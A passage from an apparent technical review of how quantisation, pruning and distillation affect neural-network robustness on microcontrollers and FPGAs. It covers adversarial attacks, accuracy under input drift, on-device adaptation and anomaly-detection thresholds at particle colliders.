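With adversarial training, QAT is about six points more accurate than PTQ, both with and without the attack. A developer who can retrain would therefore do better to quantise during training than afterwards. But the undefended QAT network's 52.6% accuracy under attack is suspiciously high. Bernhard and colleagues found that repeated gradient steps reduced the accuracy of 2-bit and 4-bit networks to 6%, and Tao and Wong's undefended 4-bit network kept only 9.1%. The attack may not have handled the rounding properly, in which case the adversarially trained QAT network's 68.6% would be too high as well.

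Costa and Pinto trained FP32 networks adversarially and then applied PTQ. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial training raised INT8 accuracy on transferred AutoAttack examples from 9.8% to 73.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.5% to 81.8%. A transferred Carlini–Wagner attack that made larger changes to the images still reduced accuracy to 18.0%. The ordinary accuracy of the INT8 person detector fell from 91.0% to 78.5%, which is a large loss for a device that is rarely attacked.

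Training against pixel changes may not stop patches, so Guesmi and colleagues also developed a defence that trains on patches while randomly varying the bit-width. On an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, patches unlike those used in training succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 74% under an earlier patch defence. The researchers say ordinary accuracy falls by less than 2%, but in their figures it falls by 3.5 points for this network and 1.5 for an 8-bit ImageNet network. Part of the method disturbs the gradients during training to hinder attackers, which could cause gradient masking. The main tests used standard patch methods, so they don't measure how the defence would perform against an attack designed to defeat it.

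### Quantised intrusion detectors

Most attack experiments use images, but small neural networks can also detect malicious traffic on home and industrial networks. In *Quantized Intrusion Detection for Resource-Constrained IoT*, Ullah, Wu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a detector designed for a common type of microcontroller. Quantisation to INT8 reduced it from 58 to 26 kB. It classified 99.1% of ordinary test data correctly and 97.5% under an attack using repeated gradient steps with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

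The detector lost only 1.6 points, while a limit of 0.03 more than halved the accuracy of the INT8 image classifier. The limits are not directly comparable, because the detector receives measurements of network traffic, not pixels. Some of these measurements depend on each other in real traffic, so an attacker cannot change them all independently.

The 97.5% accuracy also doesn't show that quantisation helped, which would require a comparison with the FP32 detector under the same attack. The attack needs gradients, which an INT8 network doesn't directly provide. If the examples came from an FP32 copy, the result is a transfer test, and in such tests the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's INT8 network ranged from 5.6% to 78.4%, depending on the attack. The detector may be robust, but a single attack of this kind is weak evidence that the device would withstand deliberate attackers.

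### What a failed attack can establish

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and check the label, but a failed attack proves much less. If an attack fails on all of 1,000 randomly chosen images, researchers can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar images, but another attack might fool the network on nearly all of them. For example, ZOO found no adversarial images for Costa and Pinto's INT8 network, but images that AutoAttack generated against the FP32 version fooled it about nine times in ten.

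When an attack fails, researchers can check whether it works at all by removing the limit on how much it may change an image. The attack should then be able to turn any image into one from another class, so accuracy should fall to nearly zero. If accuracy stays high, the attack's search is broken. The Boundary attack left both the FP32 and the INT8 person detector at their ordinary accuracy, so its failure on INT8 is not evidence that quantisation protects the detector.

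A good test also includes adversarial examples transferred from the FP32 original and an attack adapted to the defence. It counts an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. Costa and Pinto tested their image-cleaning defences on examples made for undefended networks, so their results don't cover an attacker who knows about the defence.

Failed or slow attacks can still help estimate how long an attacker would need. Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that, on the slowest microcontroller they tested, Square-L∞ would need 67.8 hours of queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.4 hours for their own method. A manufacturer can make such attacks take longer by hiding the classifier's scores and limiting how quickly the device accepts inputs. Neither measure stops an attacker who prepares adversarial examples on a copy of the FP32 network. Bernhard and colleagues consider this scenario realistic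 because many embedded classifiers use well-known architectures.

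## Experiments on accuracy when inputs drift

Inputs also drift without an attack. Researchers can measure the effect fairly directly by running the original and compressed networks on the same shifted images and counting each network's correct labels.

The drop in accuracy combines two losses. Every network loses accuracy on inputs unlike its training data, and the shared loss is the number of points the original network loses. The extra loss is how many more points the compressed network loses:

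extra loss = (Q_ordinary − Q_shifted) − (F_ordinary − F_shifted)

where F is the original's accuracy and Q the compressed network's. If the compressed network is three points worse on both kinds of input, the extra loss is zero, and an ordinary test would already have revealed the whole problem. An extra loss appears only in tests on shifted data.

Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, measured both losses for ViT-B, an image classifier far too large for a microcontroller. They quantised its weights and activations after training, then tested it at the highest of five severity levels on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs.

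| Bits | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Points lost | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (original) | 84.3% | 55.6% | 28.7 | |
| 8 | 84.1% | 54.4% | 29.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 82.7% | 47.7% | 35.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 82.9% | 47.3% | 35.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 76.8% | 28.4% | 48.4 | 19.7 |

The corruptions lower the 8-bit network's accuracy by almost 30 points, only about one of which is due to quantisation. The 4-bit version is more likely to mislead a developer, because it is almost as accurate as the original on ordinary images but loses another seven points on corrupted ones.

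The extra loss depends on the quantisation method as well as the bit-width. The 6-bit and 8-bit rows use one method, and the lower-bit rows use another. When Cha and colleagues used the second method at 6 bits, accuracy on corrupted images was 54.8% instead of 47.7%.

### Narrower margins

Quantisation can change a label only if its errors are large enough to close the margin between the top two scores. Drift can narrow that margin without making the errors larger. If fog changes the scores for "lorry" and "car" from 9.0 and 6.0 to 6.9 and 6.3, the original network still predicts "lorry", but an error that was harmless on a clear photograph may now change the label to "car".

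Cha and colleagues found that corruption narrowed the margins in ViT-B by 46%, while the rounding error stayed the same. With fewer bits, the rounding error is larger and overturns more of the narrowed margins, which is why the extra loss grows so quickly at low precision.

Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, give a theoretical argument for the same trend. They prove that, for linear models with a squared-error loss, quantisation always increases the loss on shifted inputs, by an amount proportional to 1/2^(2n) for n bits. Removing one bit therefore quadruples the increase. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or changes of label. It also doesn't subtract the gap between the quantised and original models on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't prove that there is an extra loss as defined here.

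### Activation ranges fixed on training data

Drift can also push activations outside the range that engineers chose during calibration. Suppose an 8-bit layer covers values from 0 to 6 because the calibration images produced almost nothing higher. One unit in the layer responds to cars and another to lorries, and the network picks the class whose unit has the larger activation. On an ordinary picture of a lorry, the car unit's activation is 3.5 and the lorry unit's is 4.5, and the layer stores each to within 0.012.

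In a much brighter scene, both activations double, to 7 and 9. The original network compares 7 with 9 and still outputs "lorry". The quantised layer clips both to 6, so the next layer receives no information about which was larger.

Computing the range for each input would avoid this. With a range of 0 to 9, the layer would store the two values as about 6.99 and 9. Its steps would be 50% larger, but the rounding error would still be at most 0.018.

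The main drawback of an input-dependent range is that it takes more memory, as Santini, Paissan and Farella explain in *Probabilistic Dynamic Quantization for Memory Constrained Devices*. If the range is fixed, the chip can convert each output to 8 bits immediately. Otherwise, it must first store the layer's entire output at higher precision, because the largest value can't be determined until every output has been computed. A layer that produces 16 channels of 32 by 32 values needs 16 kB at 8 bits but 64 kB at 32 bits, a quarter of the working memory on the Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense.

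Santini and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates the range before running the layer. If the weights behave like random draws with mean μ and variance σ², a layer with inputs xᵢ should produce outputs with

mean μ · Σ xᵢ and variance σ² · Σ xᵢ²

The device calculates the mean and standard deviation, then sets the range around the mean. A small calibration set determines how many standard deviations the range extends on either side. This needs almost no extra memory but takes extra time. The table shows results for two ImageNet classifiers at 8 bits, with a separate range for each channel. The corruptions vary randomly in type and severity.

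| Activation range | ResNet50, ordinary | ResNet50, corrupted | MobileNetV2, ordinary | MobileNetV2, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 80.9% | 49.6% | 72.0% | 38.7% |
| Computed for each input | 80.3% | 49.6% | 71.5% | 38.8% |
| Estimated before each layer | 78.0% | 49.2% | 71.3% | 38.4% |
| Fixed | 71.2% | 38.8% | 68.3% | 35.2% |

With fixed ranges, ResNet50 scored 9.6 points below the original model on ordinary images and almost 11 points below it on corrupted ones. Corruption therefore added only 1.2 points to the loss, and it added none for MobileNetV2. Santini and colleagues calibrated the fixed ranges on just 16 images, so poor calibration probably explains most of the difference. With one range per layer, which is less sensitive to errors in a single channel, ResNet50 scored 78.0% on ordinary images and 45.8% on corrupted ones.

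When the quantisation range depends on the input, one bright reflection can widen the range and make the steps coarser for the whole image. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) examines networks that fail badly with this kind of quantisation. Before quantisation, these networks also tended to do worse on corrupted images than networks that are robust to it, so a corruption test may give some warning of the failure.

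In the 6-bit ViT-B, Cha and colleagues found that many activations shrank into a small part of the range, while at most 0.1% of values clipped in the layers they measured. Clipping may therefore not be the usual problem. If a channel's values normally spread over 16 levels and a shift halves their spread, only eight levels remain, so values that used to be distinct round to the same number and the channel loses one bit of resolution. A fifth of the channels lost at least half a bit.

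### Disagreements on shifted data

*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of quantised networks on shifted data. It covers eight networks and 42 shifted test sets, including corrupted digits and photographs, wildlife pictures from new camera sites, and reviews from other websites. The researchers made 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the networks with Google's TensorFlow Lite and Apple's CoreML.

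They report that shift can increase the change in accuracy by up to 3.03 points, a figure that comes from ResNet20, a small image classifier, converted to 8 bits with CoreML. The quantised version went from 0.36 points more accurate than the original on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 2.67 points less accurate under Gaussian noise. Under zoom blur, however, it was 1.98 points more accurate than the original. Across all the CIFAR-10 test sets, the average absolute change in this network's accuracy was 0.89 points at 8 bits and 0.05 at 16 bits.

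Accuracy also doesn't show how often the original and quantised networks disagree. When the digit classifier LeNet-1 was converted to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, the two versions disagreed on 14 of 10,000 ordinary images and on 542 foggy ones, or about one in 18. Yet the quantised version was 0.78 percentage points more accurate than the original in fog, because quantisation corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

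Shifted data produced more disagreements than ordinary data in 241 of 294 comparisons. In one exception, a DenseNet-121 wildlife classifier converted to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite lost 19.0 points of accuracy on ordinary images but only 10.9 points on pictures from new cameras. The conversion had clearly gone wrong, and an accuracy test on ordinary images would have caught it.

Hu and colleagues also confirmed that disagreements tend to occur where margins are narrow. They trained simple classifiers to recognise disagreements from the gap between the top two probabilities, and these reached an AUROC above 0.9 in 23 of 30 cases. In one example, ResNet20 on ordinary images gave its chosen label a probability of at least 80% for 462 of 500 inputs without a disagreement and 110 of 536 inputs with a disagreement. High confidence doesn't rule out a disagreement, and on CIFAR-10 the gap was more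 than 95 percentage points in 226 disagreements.

### ImageNet classifiers from 2 to 8 bits

*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested four ImageNet architectures with three forms of quantisation-aware training, including DoReFa. The table gives the results for ResNet18 with DoReFa, averaged over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and five severities.

| Bits | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Points lost | Extra loss | Share of accuracy lost |
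|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (original) | 71.1% | 32.8% | 38.3 | | 53.9% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 31.7% | 39.8 | 1.5 | 55.7% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 30.9% | 39.7 | 1.4 | 56.3% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 23.3% | 39.0 | 0.7 | 62.6% |

Xiao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of accuracy lost, and conclude that corruption harms the 2-bit network most. But in percentage points, that network has the smallest extra loss of the three. Most of its disadvantage already appears on ordinary images, where it scores almost nine points below the original. The choice of measure matters less for the larger ResNet50. Its 2-bit version, trained with the LSQ method, has an extra loss of 3.9 points and also loses a larger share of its accuracy.

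The extra loss is between 0.7 and 1.5 points for all the 8-bit networks that trained successfully, close to the 1.1 points for ViT-B. Quantisation may not be the only cause, because the quantised networks started from the original and received further training. Most of the 8-bit versions became slightly more accurate on ordinary images but less accurate on corrupted ones, so the further training may have fitted them more closely to clean photographs. Giving the original the same amount of further training would have separated the two effects.

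Xiao and colleagues also used sequences in which a corruption changes gradually over more than 30 frames. The original ResNet18 changed its label from one frame to the next 9.8% of the time. The rate was 10.6% at 8 bits, 15.2% at 4 bits and 28.3% at 2 bits. A camera that triggers an alarm whenever the label changes would raise many more alarms with a 2-bit network, even while pointed at the same object.

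Software can alter an image before it reaches the network. Libraries decode and resize pictures in slightly different ways, and Xiao and colleagues found quantised networks more sensitive to these differences than the original networks. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies pixels instead of blending them, did the most harm. A manufacturer can largely avoid this problem by preparing the training images exactly as the device will.

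### Networks with 4-bit weights

*Recti-Q* reports the clearest example of a loss that ordinary tests don't reveal. Quantising the weights of DeiT-small, an ImageNet classifier related to ViT-B, to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.9 points, from 79.9% to 78.9%. Under the most severe change in contrast, quantisation lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, from 39.5% to 33.8%. When the model was trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, quantisation lowered its accuracy on sketches by four points but didn't change its accuracy on those three kinds of picture.

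*Recti-Q* presents the worst cases, so these figures show how large the extra loss can be, not how large it usually is. Even in these cases, most of the total loss comes from the shift itself, since the change in contrast lowered the original network's accuracy by 40 points.

ResNet50 lost only 0.15 points of accuracy to quantisation under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. This is weak evidence that ResNet50, or convolutional networks in general, can tolerate 4-bit weights, because the tool probably left nearly all the weights outside the last layer unchanged. ResNet50's file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, while DeiT-small's shrank from 84.2 to 26.2 MB, and converting just ResNet50's last layer to 4 bits would save about 7 MB. In the version for sketches, which has a much smaller last layer, the file size didn't change at all.

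*Recti-Q* also quantised only weights, so activations could not clip or lose resolution. Microcontrollers that compute in integers have to quantise both. In Cha and colleagues' tests, reducing weights from 8 to 4 bits while keeping 8-bit activations changed accuracy on corrupted images by at most 0.42 points. Reducing both to 4 bits lowered it by six to eight points. DeiT-small seems more sensitive to weight quantisation than ViT-B, but it is a smaller network, and the ViT-B figures are averages over all corruptions rather than results for the worst one.

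### When quantisation improves reliability

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They ran about 700,000 evaluations on ten vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The evaluations covered 16 quantisation methods and many settings, and included tests of detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

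At 8 bits, quantisation improved robustness to artificial corruptions by a relative 8.9% on average, but slightly reduced robustness to natural shifts, such as drawings and unusually difficult photographs. It also made the models rely more on misleading context, such as a snowy background in pictures of wolves. Simple post-training quantisation widened the relative gap in accuracy between animals in typical settings and those in misleading ones by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights.

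One proposed explanation is that rounding acts as a filter. It adds similar amounts of noise to all the features inside the model, which drowns out weak features but hardly affects strong ones. Weak features often carry fine detail. A model that depends less on them should be less affected by noise or blur in the input, but it may also lose the details that distinguish a wolf from a dog.

Much of the conflict with the other studies may arise because the researchers averaged robustness only over runs that lost less than 2% of accuracy on ordinary data. Across the study, post-training quantisation reduced accuracy by more than 5% in 44% of evaluations, and quantisation-aware training did so in 25%. The favourable result therefore applies to models that lost little accuracy when quantised. The corruption test was also milder, with four corruption types at the middle severity, whereas Cha and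 colleagues used 15 at the highest.

The models also differ. Bouguerra and colleagues found that models with more redundant weights tolerated quantisation better, and a network small enough for a microcontroller probably has less redundancy. The filter explanation doesn't fit the small ResNet20 that Hu and colleagues studied, because its 8-bit CoreML version did worse than the original under every kind of random noise.

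Quantisation had mixed effects on probability calibration. Bouguerra and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Quantisation reduced this error in nearly 40% of 8-bit evaluations. Post-training quantisation increased it by 49% in models trained on noisy web data, while quantisation-aware training reduced it by an average of 5%.

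Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities can make its confidence more accurate without changing the label. After Bouguerra and colleagues tuned this constant, fully quantised models had an average calibration error of 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. However, the originals kept the constant from their initial training, so this doesn't show that quantisation itself improves calibration. The researchers also measured calibration on ordinary data, and a constant that works there may not work after drift.

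### Pruning and rare examples

Pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them, can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while greatly reducing accuracy on a few classes. Suppose a rare animal appears in 1% of test pictures, and a pruned network correctly identifies only half as many of them as the original network did. Overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. If the camera then moves to a site where the animal appears in 20% of pictures, the same drop in accuracy on that animal lowers overall accuracy by up to ten points.

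Hooker and colleagues reported this kind of uneven damage in 2019. Networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved differently on a small set of images, many of them rare or atypical. A developer can look for it by comparing each class's accuracy before and after pruning, if the test set has enough examples of the rare classes.

Xiao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Merkle and colleagues in which pruned networks resisted adversarial attacks better than the originals. However, a network can become harder to attack on typical images while getting worse at rare ones. Resistance to attack is also weak evidence of robustness to drift. In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, quantised networks usually did better than their originals under attack but worse on corrupted inputs.

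### Quantisation-aware training and augmentation

Hu and colleagues compared four ways of training a network before quantising it. Quantisation-aware training gave the most stable results. In 10 of 12 comparisons, quantisation changed the accuracy of these networks no more than it changed the accuracy of normally trained ones. For ResNet20 at 8 bits, quantisation-aware training reduced the average change from 0.89 points to 0.05 with CoreML, but increased it from 0.20 to 0.77 with TensorFlow Lite. Developers should therefore test the quantised version made by the tool they will use.

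A quantised network is stable if it stays close to its original, but the original may itself do badly on shifted data. Before quantisation, networks from quantisation-aware training beat normally trained ones on only 5 of 20 CIFAR-10 test sets. Networks trained with Mixup, data augmentation that blends pairs of training images and their labels, beat normally trained ones on 12. Mixup was also the only method that improved accuracy on wildlife pictures from new cameras. But 8-bit quantisation with TensorFlow Lite changed the Mixup-trained ResNet20's accuracy by an average of 1.48 points.

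Augmentation may reduce the accuracy loss that any network suffers under shift, while quantisation-aware training limits the extra loss from quantisation. Using both seems sensible, but Hu and colleagues tested them separately. They also retrained networks on the inputs that had caused disagreements, which removed some disagreements but created others, so the total didn't fall.

### Small adapters

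A manufacturer may want to repair a network that is already in use without replacing all of it. *Recti-Q* leaves the quantised network alone and trains a small correction to its last layer. If u is the list of features entering that layer and W its weights, the corrected scores are

z = (W + c · BA) u

where c is a constant, and A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. For DeiT-small, the correction adds 0.34 MB. A version for a task with fewer classes needs only 6 kB, small enough to send over a slow radio link. Training uses ordinary images, so the manufacturer doesn't need examples of the drift.

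Quantisation lowered DeiT-small's accuracy by 5.6 points under the change in contrast, and the adapter recovered 2.7 of them. Under three kinds of noise, quantisation lowered accuracy by about four points, and the adapter recovered at most 0.4. At 2 bits, the network was only 4.6% accurate on ordinary images, and the adapter barely helped.

The adapter raised ResNet50's accuracy under impulse noise by 7.4 points, although quantisation had reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.15 points. The adapter must therefore have done more than recover the accuracy lost to quantisation, and it might have helped the unquantised model just as much. Testing it on the unquantised model would show how much of its benefit comes from recovering that loss.

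### Label-free adaptation on the device

A device can also adjust its network using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Many methods rely on gradients, which microcontroller software usually can't compute. Others update the averages stored in normalisation layers, which keep activations on a standard scale. But engineers merge these layers into the preceding weights before integer deployment, so the averages are no longer there to update.

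Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, found a way around this. For each channel, the device keeps the mean β and standard deviation |γ| that the activations should have on ordinary inputs. It also keeps a running mean m and variance v for recent inputs. It then replaces each value x with

x̂ = |γ| · (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a channel normally has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, but haze changes these to 2.3 and 0.5. A value of 2.8 is one standard deviation above the new mean, so the correction changes it to 1.5, which is one standard deviation above the usual mean.

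Correcting the layers of an 8-bit ResNet-20 raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruptions from 50.4% to about 71.3%. The largest gain was for changes in contrast, from 25.4% to 79.0%. Correcting three of the network's 21 layers gave 93% of the benefit. On an ESP32-S3 microcontroller, the correction took 21.9 milliseconds and 8.3 millijoules per image, adding 6.8% to the energy used to run the network.

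These accuracy figures come from batches of 64 images, but a microcontroller usually processes one image at a time. Averages from single images are noisy, so Rehan and colleagues make the running averages change more slowly when processing one image at a time. The correction uses floating-point arithmetic between the integer layers, which would probably take more time and energy on a chip without floating-point hardware.

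Rehan and colleagues report that corruption harms the 8-bit network as much as its floating-point version. The 20.9-point gain must therefore come from reducing the accuracy loss that corruption causes in both versions, not from undoing damage from quantisation.

Cha and colleagues applied a similar correction to ViT-B, just before the activations are rounded in its last four blocks and again before its final layer. At 8 bits, the correction raised accuracy on corrupted images from 54.4% to 60.4%. The original network, before rounding, scored 55.6% without the correction and gained 3.8 points with it. At 3 bits, the corrected network reached only 36.0%, so the correction could not make up for such coarse rounding.

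The alternative by Deng and colleagues runs the network twice on each batch, the second time with small random changes to some parameters, and compares the results to estimate which changes would help. In Cha and colleagues' tests at 6 bits, it reached 51.4% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 54.4% for their own correction and 47.7% without adaptation. It also took almost twice as long per image as their correction.

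Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. When Cha and colleagues applied their correction to the first four blocks instead of the last four, accuracy at 6 bits fell to 32.1%, well below the uncorrected network's. Adaptation helps less when the shift changes what objects look like. On artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, it raised the 6-bit network's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Running averages may also shift when what the camera sees changes. If only lorries pass all night, the averages will move even though the sensor is working normally. Cha and colleagues tested a stream in which images of the same class arrived close together, and accuracy was no lower than when the images arrived in random order. But their stream covered many classes overall, and a camera that watches one gate for months may not see many.

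An adapted network's output for an image depends partly on the images that came before, so a certificate for the original quantised network doesn't cover it. Extending the proof would require the verifier to check every value that the running averages could take, or the device to keep them within a range that the verifier had already checked.

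## Experiments on anomaly scores after compression

Accuracy can't be measured on inputs from outside the training classes, because they have no correct label. To catch such inputs, a device can compute an anomaly score, which should be higher for unusual inputs, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets the detector's operating point, which is its false-alarm rate on normal inputs and its detection rate on anomalies.

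Compression changes anomaly scores slightly. Changes of that size seldom alter a classifier's label, but they can greatly alter how many inputs cross an alarm threshold, because the threshold often lies far out in the tail of the score distribution.

### Computing a score

The cheapest method reuses the classifier's raw class scores z₁, z₂ and so on, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

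pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A low value for the largest probability suggests an anomaly. The energy score uses the same logits differently:

E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network that classifies vehicles outputs the logits 9 and 6 for a car, and 4 and 1 for a horse. The gap is 3 for both inputs, so softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.953 each time. The energy is −9.05 for the car and −4.05 for the horse, so a threshold on energy can separate them.

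An autoencoder doesn't need classes. Its encoder squeezes the input into a few numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. Developers train it on normal data only, so it should rebuild unusual inputs less well. The score is the reconstruction error,

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value of xᵢ. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each latent variable a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and training pushes these towards 0 and 1. The score can then measure how far they are from those values, either with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

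½ Σ (σⱼ² + μⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

or simply with Σ μⱼ². These latent scores let the device leave out the decoder, which is about half the network.

### Ties, tails and thresholds

An 8-bit score has at most 256 distinct values, so many inputs get the same score and a threshold cannot separate them. Clipping creates more ties at the top of the range, where the most unusual inputs should be.

At the Large Hadron Collider, a detector has to screen 40 million events a second. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it passes 400 normal events a second. Suppose that after quantisation, 3 in 100,000 normal events share the top score. A threshold just below that score passes 1,200 normal events a second and a threshold above it passes none, so no threshold passes 400. The detector could pass a random third of the tied events, but it would then lose two thirds of the anomalies with that score.

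AUROC, the usual summary measure, barely changes when this problem occurs. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting as half, and it equals the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. If only the highest-scoring 3 in 100,000 normal events become tied, the curve changes only at false-alarm rates between 0 and 0.00003. Because the detection rate cannot exceed 1, AUROC changes by at most 0.00003, even if the detector becomes useless at the required false-alarm rate.

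Clipping can even raise AUROC. If a normal event scores 20 and an anomaly scores 17, the pair is in the wrong order and adds nothing to AUROC. If the hardware caps both scores at 16, they tie, and AUROC counts the tie as half a correctly ordered pair.

AUROC also doesn't change when all scores shift equally, because their order stays the same. If quantisation adds 2 to every score, however, more normal inputs will exceed the old threshold. Engineers can fix this by running the quantised detector on normal data and choosing a new threshold. This requires no anomalies, but it can require a lot of normal data. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes 10 million normal inputs to see about 100 false alarms. The collider produces that many inputs in a quarter of a second, while a camera that processes one frame a second would need almost four months.

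### Simulated particle collisions

Several recent studies measure AUROC and the operating point on a public set of simulated collisions. The detectors train only on normal events, which come from known physics. The anomalies come from four hypothetical particles: one that decays into four leptons (here electrons or muons), a leptoquark, a charged boson and a neutral boson.

In *Classical Hardware Acceleration of Quantum Autoencoders for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, Ge, Addepalli and colleagues (2026) designed two autoencoders that imitate quantum circuits on an ordinary FPGA, and varied their number formats between 10 and 32 bits. In the fully quantum design, low precision gave many normal events identical scores. AUROC stayed about the same or rose, while the detection rate at 1 false alarm in 100,000 changed substantially. They conclude that the detection rate at a chosen false-alarm rate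 is a better guide than AUROC at low precision.

The format chosen for this design uses 14 bits for most stored values but 32 for the score. The wider score avoids ties caused by the final rounding, but it cannot separate events that an earlier step has made identical.

At 18 bits and above, the other design, which combines quantum-style and ordinary layers, kept its detection rate within 5% of the 32-bit value, although clipping in the tail of the normal scores inflated its AUROC. At 14 bits or fewer, numbers overflowed and performance collapsed.

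In *Hardware-Aware Tensor Networks for Real-Time Quantum-Inspired Anomaly Detection at Particle Colliders*, Addepalli, Bhattarai and colleagues (2026) used a detector that multiplies a chain of small arrays to produce one number, N, for each event. The anomaly score is |N − m|, where m is the median of N for normal events. Quantisation broadened the distribution of N, shortened its long tails and shifted its median, so the researchers had to recalibrate m.

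For example, suppose m is 50 and the alarm threshold is 40, so the detector flags events with N above 90 or below 10. If quantisation lowers every N by 3, an event that had N = 91 now has 88 and scores 38, so the detector misses it. An event that had N = 12 now has 9 and sets off a false alarm. Changing m to 47 corrects both errors, but a change in the shape of the tails would also require a new threshold.

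In this study, AUROC began to worsen at precisions below 22 bits, whereas the detection rate held down to 16 bits, the precision the researchers chose. Keeping AUROC unchanged would have required six more bits than maintaining the detection rate.

Making the detector smaller also affected AUROC and detection rate differently. In a version with about half as many weights, AUROC for the four-lepton anomaly fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, but the detection rate fell from 6.35% to 2.94%. For the charged boson, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.86, while the detection rate rose from 0.10% to 0.14%.

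All these detection rates depend on very few normal events. Addepalli and colleagues tested on 1 million normal events, so only about ten lie above the threshold. If a fixed threshold passes ten events in a million, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate is about 5 to 18 in a million, or about 190 to 740 events a second at the collider.

### A score that needed 23 bits

A normalising flow is a network that learns to transform its training data into a standard bell-shaped distribution, so it can be used to calculate how probable an input is. In the continuous version, this calculation follows the input through many small movements, which takes too long for the collider's first filter. In *It's not a FAD*, Vaselli, Pierini and colleagues (2025) therefore run the network once and base the anomaly score on the size of the first movement, adding up the squares of its 57 components.

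After training, they reduced the weights to 12 bits and most other numbers to 18. The sum of squares needed at least 23 bits to work well, and it accounted for most of the circuit's resources and its delay of 315 nanoseconds.

Squaring widens the range of numbers a format must cover. If the components range in size from 0.01 to 10, the largest is 1,000 times the smallest, but the largest square is a million times the smallest square. Adding 57 squares extends the range further. A format with too few bits will either clip the large sums, which belong to the most unusual events, or round the small squares to zero.

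For the leptoquark, quantisation lowered AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75 and the detection rate at 1 false alarm in 100,000 from 0.04% to 0.03%.

### Distillation and quantisation compared

Distillation avoids difficult arithmetic by training a small network to predict the score directly. Abson, Canelli and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, distilled a flow with about 2.6 million parameters into a network with 7,937. The smaller network's AUROC was within about 0.001 of the flow's for each of the four anomalies.

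The small network predicts a rescaled score, −log₁₀ of the share of normal training events that the large network scored as at least as unusual as the given event. A score of 5 therefore corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. This scale suits low precision because moving the threshold by one output step, 1/2,048, changes the intended false-alarm rate by only about 0.1% of its value.

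The researchers then quantised the small network with QAT. One version used 8 bits throughout the hidden layers. Another learned a separate precision for each weight, which removed 93% of the weights. The table gives their AUROC and detection rates for the four-lepton anomaly.

| Version | AUROC | 1 false alarm in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.907 | 37.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
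| 8-bit QAT | 0.906 | 35.9% | 11.6% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Mixed-precision QAT | 0.894 | 33.5% | 10.8% | 0.6% | 0.04% |

The mixed-precision network's AUROC fell by only about 0.012, but it missed nearly all the four-lepton events at the two strictest thresholds. The last column is imprecise because only 20 normal test events lie above the strictest threshold, but the column before it has 200 and shows the same drop. At 1 false alarm in 10,000, the mixed-precision network detected slightly more of the other three anomalies than the FP32 version did, so an average over many kinds of anomaly could have hidden the problem.

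Abson and colleagues also tried other bit-widths. With 1 bit, the network gave every event the same score. With 3 bits, it lost between 0.012 and 0.023 of AUROC, and with 4 bits, at most 0.004. They built circuits for the 3-bit and 4-bit versions but reported no detection rates for them. The 3-bit version lost more AUROC on the four-lepton anomaly than the mixed-precision network did, so the tail of its score distribution needs testing before use.

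The next table uses Abson and colleagues' comparison with Vaselli and colleagues' flow. Detection rates are for 1 false alarm in 100,000.

| Detector | Leptoquark AUROC | Four-lepton AUROC | Four-lepton detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, FP32 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 2.8% |
| Flow, PTQ | 0.75 | 0.81 | 3.6% |
| Flow, mixed-precision QAT | 0.77 | 0.86 | 3.4% |
| Distilled network, FP32 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 3.1% |
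| Distilled network, 8-bit QAT | 0.86 | 0.91 | 4.0% |

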